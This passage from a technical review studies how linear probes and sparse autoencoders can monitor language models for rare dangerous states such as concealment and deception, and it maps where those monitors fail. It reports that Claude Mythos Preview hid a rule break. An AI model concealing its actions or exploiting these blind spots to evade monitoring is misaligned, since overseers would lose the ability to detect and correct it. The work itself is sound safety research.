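The size of the attack makes the clean split less surprising. An attack could alter an input by 10% of the average input's length, or about 1, which is five times the largest value of a weak feature. An attacker could therefore fake or hide any weak feature, and reconstructing it no longer helped. The evidence so far comes only from toy networks, but if something similar happened in a language model, training for robustness could remove faint traces that a monitor might have used, whether or not they were rare.

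### Rare but strongly represented

In the toy model, the benefit of storing a feature is proportional to its base rate times its importance. In the running example with k = 100, storing a feature with a base rate of one in a million and 100 times the usual importance lowers the loss about as much as storing an average feature. A dangerous state could plausibly be that important if it drives behaviour. For instance, whether a speaker is lying affects the wording of a whole reply and what the speaker says later, so a model that tracks it can predict many tokens better.

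Anthropic found concealment features active in Claude Mythos Preview while it hid that it had broken a rule, which supports this view. Some results in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a study of linear probes trained on Google's open model Gemma 2 9B, also support it. Probes trained on one part of a deception dataset and tested on another part of it had an AUROC of at least 0.993 for nine of ten datasets. The activations clearly differ between honest and deceptive answers in these settings. But the datasets contained many deceptive examples, and a probe may pick up some other difference between the two groups.

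A readable direction also may not be the one that drives behaviour. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found that the directions that detect deception can differ from those that control it. A monitor can work by detecting a by-product of the dangerous state, but the behaviour might occur without that by-product in a new situation.

The argument from importance has another gap, because "importance" here means effect on the training loss. A state can have little effect on the loss and still matter greatly to people. If it affects only a few tokens in unusual situations, training does little to make the network represent it well.

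### A combination with no direction of its own

A dangerous state might instead consist of common features that are harmless separately. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, built a monitor on this idea. They trained a classifier to detect elements such as making a threat or handling a payment, and wrote logical rules that combine them. Their phishing rule requires the model to be creating content and telling someone to click a link, grant access or give personal information. In 54% of the malicious dialogues they detected, several elements were active on the same token. This shows that combinations can be useful for detection, but the model may still have a separate direction for phishing.

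Theory suggests that a model has no dedicated representation for most combinations of features. A million features form about 500 billion pairs. Shi and colleagues review a result for networks with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision. If such a network must be able to compute any chosen list of pairwise combinations, the length of the list can grow only about as fast as d²/log d. Particular collections of pairs can need fewer resources, but training does not favor computing a combination that seldom helps the network's predictions.

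Correlated features can also lose their separate directions. Elhage and colleagues found that when two features usually occur together and the network has room for only one, it stores their sum and discards their difference. If that happened to the earlier pair, "the user wants malware" and "the text discusses malware", a monitor could not distinguish an attacker from a security researcher.

A rare state without its own direction is not necessarily harder to detect. Suppose that two elements are each active on 1% of tokens at strength 1, with d = 4,096 and k = 100, and that they occur together only in the dangerous state, on one token in a million. A single linear probe adds the two readings and must distinguish a total of 2 from the total of 1 that either element produces alone. At one false alarm per million tokens, it detects 74% of cases, compared with 95% for a state with its own direction.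 A rule that applies a threshold to each element separately detects about 99%, because most harmless tokens contain neither element and would trigger a false alarm only if both readings were wrong at once. Training examples of the elements are also much easier to find than examples of the state.

The rule's advantage depends on the elements never occurring together harmlessly. A training course on phishing might contain all the elements of a phishing email. If one token in 10,000 belonged to such a text, false alarms would outnumber real cases by about 100 to one. The purpose of the text may distinguish false alarms from real cases, but the elements do not capture it.

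Other results from Natarajan and colleagues suggest that deception in general has no single direction either. A standard probe, trained on a model told to pretend to be honest or deceptive, averaged an AUROC of 0.689 across the ten datasets. The best single probe reached 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because the choice used the test results. On one dataset about lying under pressure, the standard probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing, while a probe aimed at that kind of lie scored 0.697.

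These results could mean that the model has several directions for different kinds of deception, or that the probes rely on details of each scenario, such as the pressure, topic and instructions. A test could separate the two explanations by comparing deceptive and honest answers that match in these details. If a probe still distinguished them in scenarios it was not trained on, the activations would have to carry information about deception beyond those details.

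## Learning the directions: where sparse autoencoders fail

The calculations so far took the feature directions as given. These directions are unknown for a language model, so researchers estimate the dictionary from activations, usually by training an SAE. Training adjusts the encoder together with the decoder, which holds the learned directions. An SAE can fail because its directions are wrong, or because its encoder misidentifies which directions are active even when the directions are right.

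In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained some of the best-known SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The three SAEs had about 1, 4 and 34 million directions. In each, fewer than 300 directions were active on an average token, and these explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. Many directions had clear meanings, such as lying and power-seeking. But the true dictionary was unknown, so Templeton and colleagues could not measure how much of it the SAEs had found. Evidence on how much SAEs find comes mostly from artificial data.

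### Whether the data determine the dictionary

An SAE can have a low reconstruction error even if it has learned the wrong directions. For example, an SAE trained on d-dimensional activations could have 2d learned directions that point both ways along d perpendicular axes. ReLU splits each coordinate of the activation into a positive and a negative part, and the decoder recombines them, so the error is zero for every activation and any choice of axes. Only the pressure towards few active directions rules this solution out, because the solution uses about d directions on every input.

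Bal measured how much this pressure matters by training SAEs with 128 directions on the toy network that stores 22 features in eight dimensions. An SAE that kept the 13 largest strengths on each input had a reconstruction error of 0.0003 but found only 11% of the 22 directions. One that kept only four found all 22, but its error was 34 times as large, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would have selected the worse dictionary. Fewer than two features were active on an average input, which left the first SAE many spare directions it could use to imitate the activation.

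Theory is more encouraging when the sparsity is right. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation is exactly a non-negative combination of at most k feature directions, that the dictionary never shrinks a combination of 2k directions too much, and that every set of k features can occur, at varied strengths. They prove that no other dictionary of this kind can reproduce all activations with fewer active directions per input. A smaller dictionary needs at least 2k active directions on some input, and a dictionary with the same number of directions and the same k must contain the same directions, possibly in a different order.

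The condition on sets of features is hard to meet for a rare dangerous state. If concealment occurred only alongside writing code, and always in the same proportion, a single direction for the mixture would fit the data as well as two separate ones. The theorem also applies to a dictionary that fits the data perfectly, and it does not guarantee that a particular training method will find one.

### What one encoding step cannot do

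An encoder can fail to recover sparse codes even when the dictionary is perfect. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an encoder consisting of one linear map and a nonlinearity cannot recover all sparse codes when m is larger than d and at least two features can be active, even where compressed sensing guarantees that recovery is possible. The paper calls the difference between the encoder's output and the best sparse code the amortisation gap, because the encoder spreads the computation of inference over all inputs by learning one rule in advance.

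Suppose a ReLU encoder returned every non-negative strength exactly. The weights bᵢ for feature i would have to satisfy bᵢ·aᵢ = 1 to return its strength when it is active alone, and bᵢ·aⱼ = 0 for every other feature j, since otherwise the output for i would change when j was also active. The m × m matrix of these products would then be the identity, which has rank m. But its rank is at most d, as for the linear readouts discussed earlier.

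The theorem shows only that the gap is not zero. In their basic experiment, with 16 features in eight dimensions and three features active at once, O'Neill and colleagues replaced the encoder with networks that had an extra layer. They report large gains for little extra computation, and more interpretable features on activations from GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses fully trained SAEs when features share dimensions as opposite pairs or regular polygons. It finds that the true directions minimise the reconstruction error in these cases, but the SAE can still get the strengths wrong. In one example, two features with opposite directions have strengths of 1.0 and 0.8, so the activation contains only the difference. In the SAE's output, the stronger feature shrinks to 0.2 and the other vanishes to 0.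 In another example, three features arranged in a triangle, like malware, cooking and French in the first section, have strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0.

A better encoder would not recover the true strengths in either example, because both have too many active features for their geometry. With the opposite pair, strengths of 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation as the true strengths of 1.0 and 0.8. In the triangle, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation as the true 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. A search for the sparsest solution would also pick these wrong answers. With the opposite pair, the SAE even reconstructs the activation perfectly, so further training would not correct the mistake.

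Cui and colleagues also prove that recovery becomes exact in the limit where each feature is almost always zero. In that limit, at most one feature is active at a time, whereas the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet used up to a few hundred directions on an average token. The proof assumes that no two directions overlap positively, which is possible for at most 2d directions in d dimensions. For d = 4,096 that is 8,192, so the result does not extend to a layer with a million features, whose overlaps are small but can be positive or negative. The result also covers only the minimum of the loss, not how long training takes to reach it when features are very rare.

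### Combinations withheld from training

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran the most detailed test of both possible failures in the experiment where FISTA with the true dictionary was about 97% accurate on withheld combinations of features. Feature 1, the one to be detected, appears only with features from the first half of the list during training, and only with features from the second half in the test. A decoder that detects feature 1 by relying on the features that usually appear with it therefore does well in training but badly in the test.

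The experiments used m = 50, 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000, with k = 10. FISTA's accuracy hardly changed with m, so the activations always contained enough information, but four types of SAE were much less accurate. A classifier trained on the SAEs' codes had no consistent advantage over one trained on the raw activations at any value of m.

The comparison also included classical dictionary learning, which alternates between finding a sparse code for every training example, using FISTA and the current dictionary, and updating the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error. Up to m = 500, this method reached 92% accuracy on the withheld combinations, against 83% for the linear probe. At larger sizes it fell behind the probe. Barin-Pacela and colleagues track its decline with the mean correlation coefficient, which is the average correlation between the strengths of each learned direction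 and those of the true feature paired with it, with 1 being a perfect match. By m = 10,000 the coefficient had dropped to about 0.3, while FISTA with the true dictionary stayed at 0.95 or above.

More training data helped classical dictionary learning but not SAEs. With m = 100 and d = 47, the coefficient for dictionary learning rose from about 0.5 with 100 examples to 0.98 with 1,000. Two of the SAE types stayed between 0.35 and 0.45 even with 100,000 examples. A third, JumpReLU, which gives each direction its own threshold, fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

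### Encoder or dictionary

To test whether the encoder or the dictionary was the limiting factor, Barin-Pacela and colleagues froze the dictionary of a trained SAE and replaced its encoder with FISTA. For most SAE types the coefficient changed little, staying between about 0.15 and 0.4 whether FISTA started from zero or from the SAE encoder's output. Classical dictionary learning reached 0.75 to 0.95 at sizes where it worked. Changing the l1 penalty by three orders of magnitude did not close the gap. They conclude that the dictionary is the limiting factor.

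Better inference cannot make up for wrong directions, because iterative decoders subtract each feature they find using its learned direction. If that direction has a cosine of c with the true one, subtracting the best multiple of it leaves a fraction √(1 − c²) of the feature's contribution in the residual. This fraction is 37% at c = 0.93 and 95% at c = 0.3, where the subtraction removes almost no interference. At m = 5,000, the cosines in the experiment were between about 0.2 and 0.35 for both SAEs and classical dictionary learning.

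Some evidence in the paper's appendix suggests that the encoder also limits recovery, although the abstract names dictionary learning and "not the inference procedure" as the bottleneck. In one experiment that varied d/m, FISTA with the true dictionary jumped to near-perfect recovery at a threshold, as compressed sensing predicts, but SAEs levelled off at 0.2 to 0.5 however large d became. The appendix attributes this plateau to the encoder. According to another passage there, replacing the encoder closes part of the gap.

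TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest strengths, show how both explanations can be right, since their main limit was the encoder at m = 100 and the dictionary at m = 5,000. At m = 100, their directions were good, with an average cosine of 0.93, and FISTA on this dictionary reached a coefficient of about 0.87. The SAE's own encoder was much worse, as only about half of the directions it activated belonged to active features. At m = 5,000, the dictionary was wrong, and only 3% of the directions that the encoder activated were correct.

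A shortage of data may explain part of the failure at scale. The experiments across sizes all used 5,000 training examples, so with k = 10, each feature was active in about 500 examples when m = 100 but only about five when m = 10,000. Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the amount of data only at m = 100, where classical dictionary learning had a coefficient of only 0.5 when each feature appeared about ten times. The results at m = 10,000 therefore do not show whether large dictionaries are inherently hard to learn or whether each feature was too rare in the training set.

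### SAEs with iterative encoders

If the encoder is part of the problem, one remedy is to build several rounds of decoding into the SAE and train the dictionary through them. MP-SAE does this with matching pursuit, adding one direction per round. IHT-SAE, which Vompa introduced in 2026, starts from a TopK encoder's output and revises it by iterative hard thresholding with learned step sizes. Unlike MP-SAE, it can drop a direction it picked wrongly.

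Vompa compared both with a TopK SAE on CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, and on Qwen3-4B, an open language model from Alibaba. Every SAE had a dictionary of 4d directions, with at most 32 active at once. The table shows how much of the variance each SAE explained and how much the model's loss rose when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activation.

| Encoder | CLIP: variance explained | CLIP: increase in loss | Qwen3-4B: increase in loss |
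|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, one step | 70.0% | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 rounds | 75.1% | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 rounds | 75.8% | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| MP-SAE, 32 rounds | 76.2% | 0.020 | 0.041 |

On CLIP, both methods cut the damage by about half or more. MP-SAE did the same on the language model, but IHT-SAE barely helped with four rounds and made the damage worse with 16. According to Vompa, this is because a few strengths in language models are far larger than the rest, and matching pursuit subtracts these before finding weaker ones. All the SAEs explained about 99.9% of the variance on Qwen3-4B, so that measure hardly distinguished an SAE that did little damage from one that did three times as much.

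The extra rounds require more computation. One round of IHT-SAE takes about as much as a full pass through the TopK SAE, and 32 rounds of MP-SAE take as much as 16 of IHT-SAE. The comparison on real models measures reconstruction, not whether the learned directions match the model's features or whether any of them detects a rare state.

### How common a concept has to be

A feature's base rate has little effect on recovery with a known dictionary but a large effect on learning one. If an SAE ignores a feature with base rate p and strength s, its average squared error rises by about ps². A feature 100 times rarer than another must therefore be ten times as strong to add the same error when ignored. Instead of learning a rare feature, an SAE can use a spare direction to split a common feature into finer variants. In the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, one "San Francisco" direction in the smallest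 split into two in the next and eleven in the largest.

The penalty on strengths adds a cutoff that does not depend on base rate. Templeton and colleagues rescaled the activations so that their squared length averaged d, and added 5 to the loss for each unit of strength. For an isolated feature, the loss (s − f)² + 5f is lowest when the stored strength f is s − 2.5, or zero if s is below 2.5. With d = 4,096, a strength of 2.5 is about 4% of a typical activation's length. By this calculation, the SAE would store a fainter feature as zero, however common it was.

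Rare features are also slow to learn. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) points out that the average update to an isolated feature's learned direction is proportional to the feature's base rate, so the same error gets a smaller correction if the feature is rarer. The paper proposes a training method that divides out the base rate, and reports that this method improves the learning of rare features.

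Templeton and colleagues measured how these effects add up. They took 100 to 200 concepts each from chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, counted how often each name appeared in a sample of text similar to the SAEs' training data, and checked whether any direction was specific to that concept. Common elements almost always had one, unlike rare ones. In all three SAEs, a concept became more likely than not to have a direction at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live directions (those active at least once in a sample of ten million tokens). A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would thus need an SAE with about a billion live directions.

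The share of directions that were dead, meaning they never fired in the sample, was 2% in the smallest SAE and 65% in the largest, which had about 12 million live directions. Some of the dead directions may only have been very rare, since a feature with a base rate of one in ten million has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of ten million.

By this rule, a concealment feature with a base rate of one in a million would be borderline for the smallest of the three SAEs, and the largest should learn it easily. However, the rule comes from concepts whose frequency can be measured by counting a single word, and a hidden state of the model has no such word. The rule also depends on how often the state occurs in the SAE's training data rather than in use, and that data may contain far fewer examples of concealment by AI agents than by people.

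A missing direction also doesn't mean that the model lacks the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but even the largest SAE had directions for only about 60% of them. The reconstruction may still contain the information, spread over several broader directions, but a monitor that reads one direction would miss it. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports a small example of the same failure, using labelled photographs of birds. Very few birds in the set have purple undersides, and none of the four images retrieved for the direction that best matched this label showed a bird with a purple underside.

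In a theoretical counterpart, Peng and colleagues prove that an SAE with n directions, trained close to the optimum and with suitable sparsity, recovers every feature whose base rate exceeds a constant times the combined base rates of all features beyond the n most common. As n grows, the guarantee extends to less common features, but it is weak for the rare ones that matter for monitoring. If base rates fall as one over the square of a feature's rank, an SAE with a million directions is guaranteed to recover on the order of a thousand features. If they fall only as one over the rank, as word frequencies roughly do, the sum over the remaining features is so large that the theorem guarantees almost nothing until n is close to m. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

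They also tested the idea on two large models that turn whole texts into vectors, with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 directions. About 70% of the directions in an SAE of size 4,096 had a close match in every larger one, and more common features were more likely to persist. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of directions matched. This is evidence that SAEs find something stable about common features, and it suggests that rarer features could be reached by training on text where they occur more often. Someone who wants a direction for concealment by agents could fill the training set with transcripts of agents concealing things. They would first have to find or produce those transcripts, which could also be used to train a supervised probe.

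### Directions that stay silent

An SAE may have a direction for the dangerous state that fails to respond to some cases of it. One cause is feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described. In Bal's summary, a direction that seems to represent a general concept stays inactive on some inputs where the concept is plainly present, because a more specific direction activates instead.

The sparsity penalty favours leaving a general feature's direction inactive when a more specific feature is present. Suppose "deception" and "lying about test results" have perpendicular directions, and the specific feature is never active without the general one. When both have strength 1, representing them separately takes a total strength of 2. A single direction halfway between them reproduces the same activation with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours the merged direction.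 The general "deception" direction is then inactive when the model lies about test results, so a monitor that reads only that direction misses those lies.

Peng and colleagues observed the pattern in directions that respond to the first letters of an input. In an SAE of size 512, a direction for the letter "a" was active on 96% of inputs beginning with "ab", 88% of those with "ap" and 99% of those with "as". In an SAE of size 2,048, the closest equivalent was active on 24%, 34% and 39% of the same three groups, and separate directions for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of the rest.

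Researchers disagree about whether larger SAEs solve the problem. According to Bal, Chanin and colleagues found that changing the size or sparsity of SAEs for language models did not remove absorption. Peng and colleagues found that the direction for "a" became more reliable again in their largest SAEs. The dip in reliability also disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active directions as the largest, so they suspect that the main cause is too strict a limit on active directions. But their models produce one vector for a whole text, and these vectors may behave differently from the single-token activations that a monitor would read.

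A learned direction can fail to fire when its feature is present even if no general concept and special case are involved. In Bal's toy network, some features lie in opposite directions, and one learned direction can match both features in such a pair if the comparison ignores the sign. Because of the ReLU, it fires for only one of them. In a well-trained SAE, 22 features closely matched a learned direction, but for 2 of them that direction never fired when the feature was present. In a badly trained SAE, there were 17 such features, mostly because other directions filled the few active places.

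Bal also looked for 83 everyday concepts in a published SAE for GPT-2 small. Only seven had a closely matching direction, and one of those directions was inactive when its concept was present. Seven matches are too few to give a reliable failure rate, but the lack of a close match for the other 76 concepts shows how much a dictionary can miss. Templeton and colleagues checked carefully that their directions were active only when the concept was there. They found it much harder to measure how often a direction is active when its concept is present, which is the detection rate a monitor depends on.

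### SAE readouts against plain probes

A practical way to test SAEs without knowing the true directions is to train one simple classifier on the SAE's strengths and another on the raw activations, then compare their accuracy on labelled text. Kantamneni and colleagues ran tests of this kind in 2025 and found no advantage for SAEs. Barin-Pacela and colleagues repeated the comparison with two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and added classical dictionary learning with FISTA. They used eight text-classification datasets, including ones on professions in biographies, sentiment in product reviews and programming languages.

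| Average accuracy | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Classical dictionary learning with FISTA | 92.38% | 95.79% |
| Linear probe on raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| SAE | 92.21% | 94.63% |

On Gemma, the SAE scored below the probe on seven of the eight datasets. Classical dictionary learning beat the SAE on all eight, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points, and beat the probe on six. This partly reverses the earlier result, since an unsupervised dictionary can at least match a probe if the decoder solves each input separately. But the average margin over the probe was only 0.17 points on both models, and on Pythia the probe's accuracy varied by about as much between training runs, so the gain would hardly justify running FISTA on every token.

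These datasets also favour probes, because they contain thousands of labelled examples of common properties and their test texts resemble the training texts. No public benchmark of natural text withholds known combinations of concepts, so nobody has yet checked whether FISTA's large advantage on artificial data carries over. Average accuracy is also a poor guide to detection at an FPR of one in a million.

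An SAE's remaining advantage is that it needs no labels. *Position* (2025) argues for using SAEs to discover unknowns, and Anthropic's use of concealment features to study Claude Mythos Preview comes close to that. If people can name a state and find or produce a few examples of it, they can train a probe for it without first learning a million other directions.

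## Training a probe from a handful of positive examples

The simplest way to train a probe for concealment is to take the average activation of tokens with the state, subtract the average activation of tokens without it, and use the difference as the probe's weights. Tokens without the state are plentiful, so the quality of the estimate depends mostly on n, the number of positive examples.

### Interference left in the estimate

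In the running example, feature directions are random vectors of length 1, k other features are active at strength 1 on every token, and there is no noise. A positive token then has the activation a + v, where a is the concealment direction and v is the sum of the k other active directions. These are almost at right angles to one another, so v has a squared length of about k. Averaging over n independent positives keeps a and reduces the squared length of the rest to about k/n. Subtracting the average of many negatives removes what all tokens have in common and adds almost no error. The estimated direction is therefore

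w = a + u, where u has a squared length of about k/n.

Concealment on a new token raises the reading w·x by about 1, because u is nearly at right angles to a. But w has a squared length of about 1 + k/n, so it picks up more interference than a would. Dividing the signal by the standard deviation of this interference gives the separation between readings with and without concealment:

separation = √(d/k) / √(1 + k/n).

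The AUROC is Φ(separation/√2), and the detection rate is Φ(separation − q), where q again depends on the chosen FPR. The table gives original calculations for d = 4,096 and k = 100, with the FPR counted per token.

| Positive examples | Separation | AUROC | Detection at 1% FPR | Detection at an FPR of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 5% | 0.002% |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.91 | 35% | 0.2% |
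| 100 | 4.5 | 0.999 | 99% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 6.1 | above 0.999 | above 99.9% | 91% |
| True direction | 6.4 | above 0.999 | above 99.9% | 95% |

A probe trained on ten positive examples reaches an AUROC that would count as a success in many papers, but it misses almost every positive case at the strictest threshold. Catching half of the cases at that threshold takes about 123 positive examples. The formula includes neither the number of stored features nor the base rate, though the base rate does matter when collecting the examples.

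When n is much smaller than k, the separation is roughly √(nd)/k. Doubling k, the number of active features, therefore halves the separation, and restoring it takes four times as many positives. With the true direction, doubling k would reduce the separation only by a factor of √2. *When predict can also explain* (2024) analyses the same classifier with equal numbers of examples from two classes. It also finds that the error falls towards zero as examples accumulate and rises with noise in dimensions unrelated to the classes.

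The derivation assumes that the positive examples are independent. Ten tokens from one conversation share many active features, so part of their interference is also shared and doesn't average out. If the interference on any two positive tokens has a correlation of 0.25, averaging over any number of them reduces it no more than averaging over four independent examples would.

### How abundant negatives help

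If there are as many negatives as positives, the negatives' average contains as much leftover interference as the positives' average, so k/n in the formula becomes 2k/n. Adding unlimited negatives to a balanced training set therefore improves the probe as much as doubling the number of both positives and negatives. With 10 positives, unlimited negatives raise the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.91, and with 100 positives, from 0.996 to 0.999.

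With abundant negatives, one can also estimate the covariance matrix for reweighting the probe. Reweighting hardly helped in the earlier calculation, where interference was spread evenly over all dimensions, but real activations are less even. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the variation in its data, mostly short true and false statements, had an effective dimension below 100 in a model with 8,192 dimensions. A monitor's traffic is probably more varied than these statements.

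A plain difference of means performs poorly when interference is uneven across dimensions. Suppose 99% of the variance in the running example lies in 100 of the 4,096 dimensions, and every dimension also has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. With ten positives, the separation falls from 1.9 to 0.3, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.59. Reweighting with the exact covariance matrix raises the separation to 4.2, because most of the concealment direction lies in the low-variance dimensions. The probe would then detect 30% of cases at an FPR of one in a million.

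The difficulty is estimating the covariance matrix accurately enough. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) points out that the matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free parameters, or 8.4 million for d = 4,096, and that inverting it carries every error into the probe. It is easy to collect enough harmless tokens to estimate that many parameters, but a few hundred negatives are not enough without strong assumptions.

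### Few positives in practice

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) report the closest experiment to this situation in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They trained probes to recognise spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9B, and dishonest answers from those of Llama-3.3-70B. The dishonest answers came from MASK, a benchmark that first establishes what the model believes and then pressures it to say something else. In both tasks they kept only examples where the model knew the right answer, so that a probe could not succeed by detecting when the model didn't know it.

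They compared balanced training sets with sets that combined the same positives with 1,750 harmless emails or 340 honest answers. With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. Detection at a 1% false positive rate rose by 9.3 percentage points on spam and 3.4 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain in AUROC was at most 0.007. The derivation predicts the same pattern, since leftover interference matters less as n grows.

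The benefit did not clearly extend to text-message spam. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the email probes on text messages, extra negatives raised the AUROC by 0.012 with 1 to 10 positives but lowered detection at a 1% FPR by 3.1 points. With more positives, extra negatives made both measures slightly worse. A boundary that closely fits 1,750 ordinary emails may partly reflect what ordinary emails look like.

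In tests on Qwen3 models of different sizes, probes on larger models tended to need fewer positive examples, especially in the range from 1 to 10, although there were exceptions. If this trend holds for harder concepts, it would partly offset the problem that dangerous states are rare.

The word "reliable" in the title is stronger than these tests support. Half of each test set was positive, and the lowest FPR was 1%. AUROC and detection at a fixed FPR don't depend on the share of positives, but the fraction of alarms that are correct does. A probe that detects 35% of cases at a 1% FPR is right in 97% of its alarms on a balanced set, but at a base rate of one in a million it would be right about once in 29,000 alarms. Tyagi and Heimersheim also warn that spam is a simple concept for a language model, and that success in detecting it doesn't guarantee success on new, complex kinds of misalignment.

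### Adding synthetic positives

If real positives are scarce, a language model can write more. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave GPT-4o-mini between 1 and 10 real spam emails and asked for new ones that differed in structure. Doubling the positives with these generated emails raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.026 and detection at a 1% FPR by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the real emails did. Increasing the positives tenfold or twentyfold made performance worse, particularly when there were very few real emails.

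Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes began to fit the generator's style, and they found that some of the synthetic emails were very similar. The averaging argument shows how this could happen. If every synthetic text shares a stylistic feature that real texts lack, that feature enters the positives' average at half its strength when half the positives are synthetic, and at 95% of its strength after a twentyfold increase. Probes that compare an activation with each class's average, and so most closely resemble the difference of means, got much worse, while probes that use SAE strengths kept improving.

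The variety of synthetic examples can matter more than their number. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes for Gemma-3-27B on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations, half of them positive. The probes for high-stakes situations and harmful replies each typically achieved half of their possible improvement with 22 conversations. A probe for whether a reply follows the user's instruction needed 164.

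When Checkervarty trained and tested probes on a single kind of conversation, such as unjustified refusals, 7 to 11 examples gave half the improvement for all three concepts, so individual kinds of instruction-following failure were not much harder to learn. The concepts differed in how well a probe trained on one kind of synthetic conversation worked on other kinds, with an AUROC of 0.98 for high-stakes situations, 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for instruction following. Deception probably resembles instruction following in this respect, since Natarajan and colleagues' probes performed unevenly across types of lie. A developer can check this before deployment by generating several kinds of deception, training on one and testing on the rest.

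### What staged positives teach

People can also produce positives by telling a model to lie or by placing it in a scenario that rewards lying. The danger is that the probe learns a correlate of the staged setting instead of the state. Suppose that in every training positive a "role-play" feature is active at strength 1 alongside deception, and that the negatives are ordinary text. However many positives there are, their average contains both directions, so the probe becomes a + b, where b is the role-play direction. In the running example it gives these readings:

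| New token | Average reading |
|---|---|
| Lie in a role-play | 2 |
| Lie without role-play | 1 |
| Honest role-play | 1 |
| Ordinary text | 0 |

On held-out lies from the same staged setting, this probe has a separation of 9.1 from ordinary text, so it looks better than the true direction, which has 6.4. But it cannot distinguish a real lie from honest role-play. If the role-play feature had strength 2, honest role-play would score 4 and a real lie would still score 1, so the AUROC between them would be close to zero. Adding honest role-play to the negatives would help, whereas adding more ordinary text would not.

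Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) used matched negatives of this kind in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, an early and influential study of Llama-3.3-70B. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) describes and reuses the design. A system prompt tells the model that it is either an honest or a deceptive assistant, the user asks for a fact, and the reply begins with the same true statement in both cases. The statement stops five words before its end, when it could still become true or false. The probe trains only on the reply, so it cannot use vocabulary to tell the two cases apart. The two cases differ in their instructions, though, and no training example contains a completed lie.

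Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported detecting at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) replicated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in how the released code set the alarm threshold. After they corrected it, detection was 73.2%.

Bajwa and Poesio trained the same kind of probe on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Several versions reached an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out facts. The best scored 0.992 on a dataset where, as in training, only the context makes an answer deceptive. On role-play scenarios where the honest and deceptive answers themselves differ, the best probe scored 0.706, compared with 0.964 for the original probe on the 70B model. They consider model size a plausible reason for the gap.

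Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, tested two of the original probes for false alarms. They collected cases that look deceptive but deceive nobody: sarcasm, a game of giving only wrong answers, a medieval peasant's worldview, an actor rehearsing a deceptive line, and a translator translating such a line. The probes often flagged these as deceptive. They may be responding to false statements, which some of the texts contain, or to a theatrical setting, rather than to an intent to deceive.

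The wording of the instructions also has a large effect on probe performance. Natarajan and colleagues wrote 57 pairs of honest and dishonest system prompts, some aimed at particular types of deception and others varying only the phrasing. The choice of pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, so a good result with one pair is weak evidence of how another would perform.

### Lies without an instruction

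Probes trained on instructed lies transfer in part to lies that a model tells without an instruction. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* compared the two kinds of lie in Llama-3.1-70B, eliciting the spontaneous ones with scenarios that included an incentive to deceive. A probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous ones, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous lies. The probe trained on spontaneous lies had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed ones. Finer distinctions did not transfer reliably. A probe trained to tell fabrication from omission in instructed lies correctly labelled only 16% of spontaneous fabrications.

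The deception directions in the two settings had a cosine of roughly 0.5. In the running example, a probe at that angle to the true direction keeps half its separation, as if the state were half as strong. It would detect only 6% of cases at an FPR of one in a million, although its AUROC would still be 0.99. This is only an illustration, because a plain cosine is an unreliable guide to transfer. Ying and colleagues found that it explained 56% of the variance in transfer performance across their datasets, whereas a cosine that gives more weight to directions in which activations vary explained 98%.

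Such probes fail almost completely on other kinds of lie. Ying and colleagues tested sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons an answer it had chosen on its own in order to agree with a user who claims expertise. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe trained on all their datasets together did well on every one, so the activations contained a usable direction that narrower training had missed. The probe in the previous section failed in the same way on withheld feature combinations, because it relied on other features that accompanied its target feature in training but not in testing.

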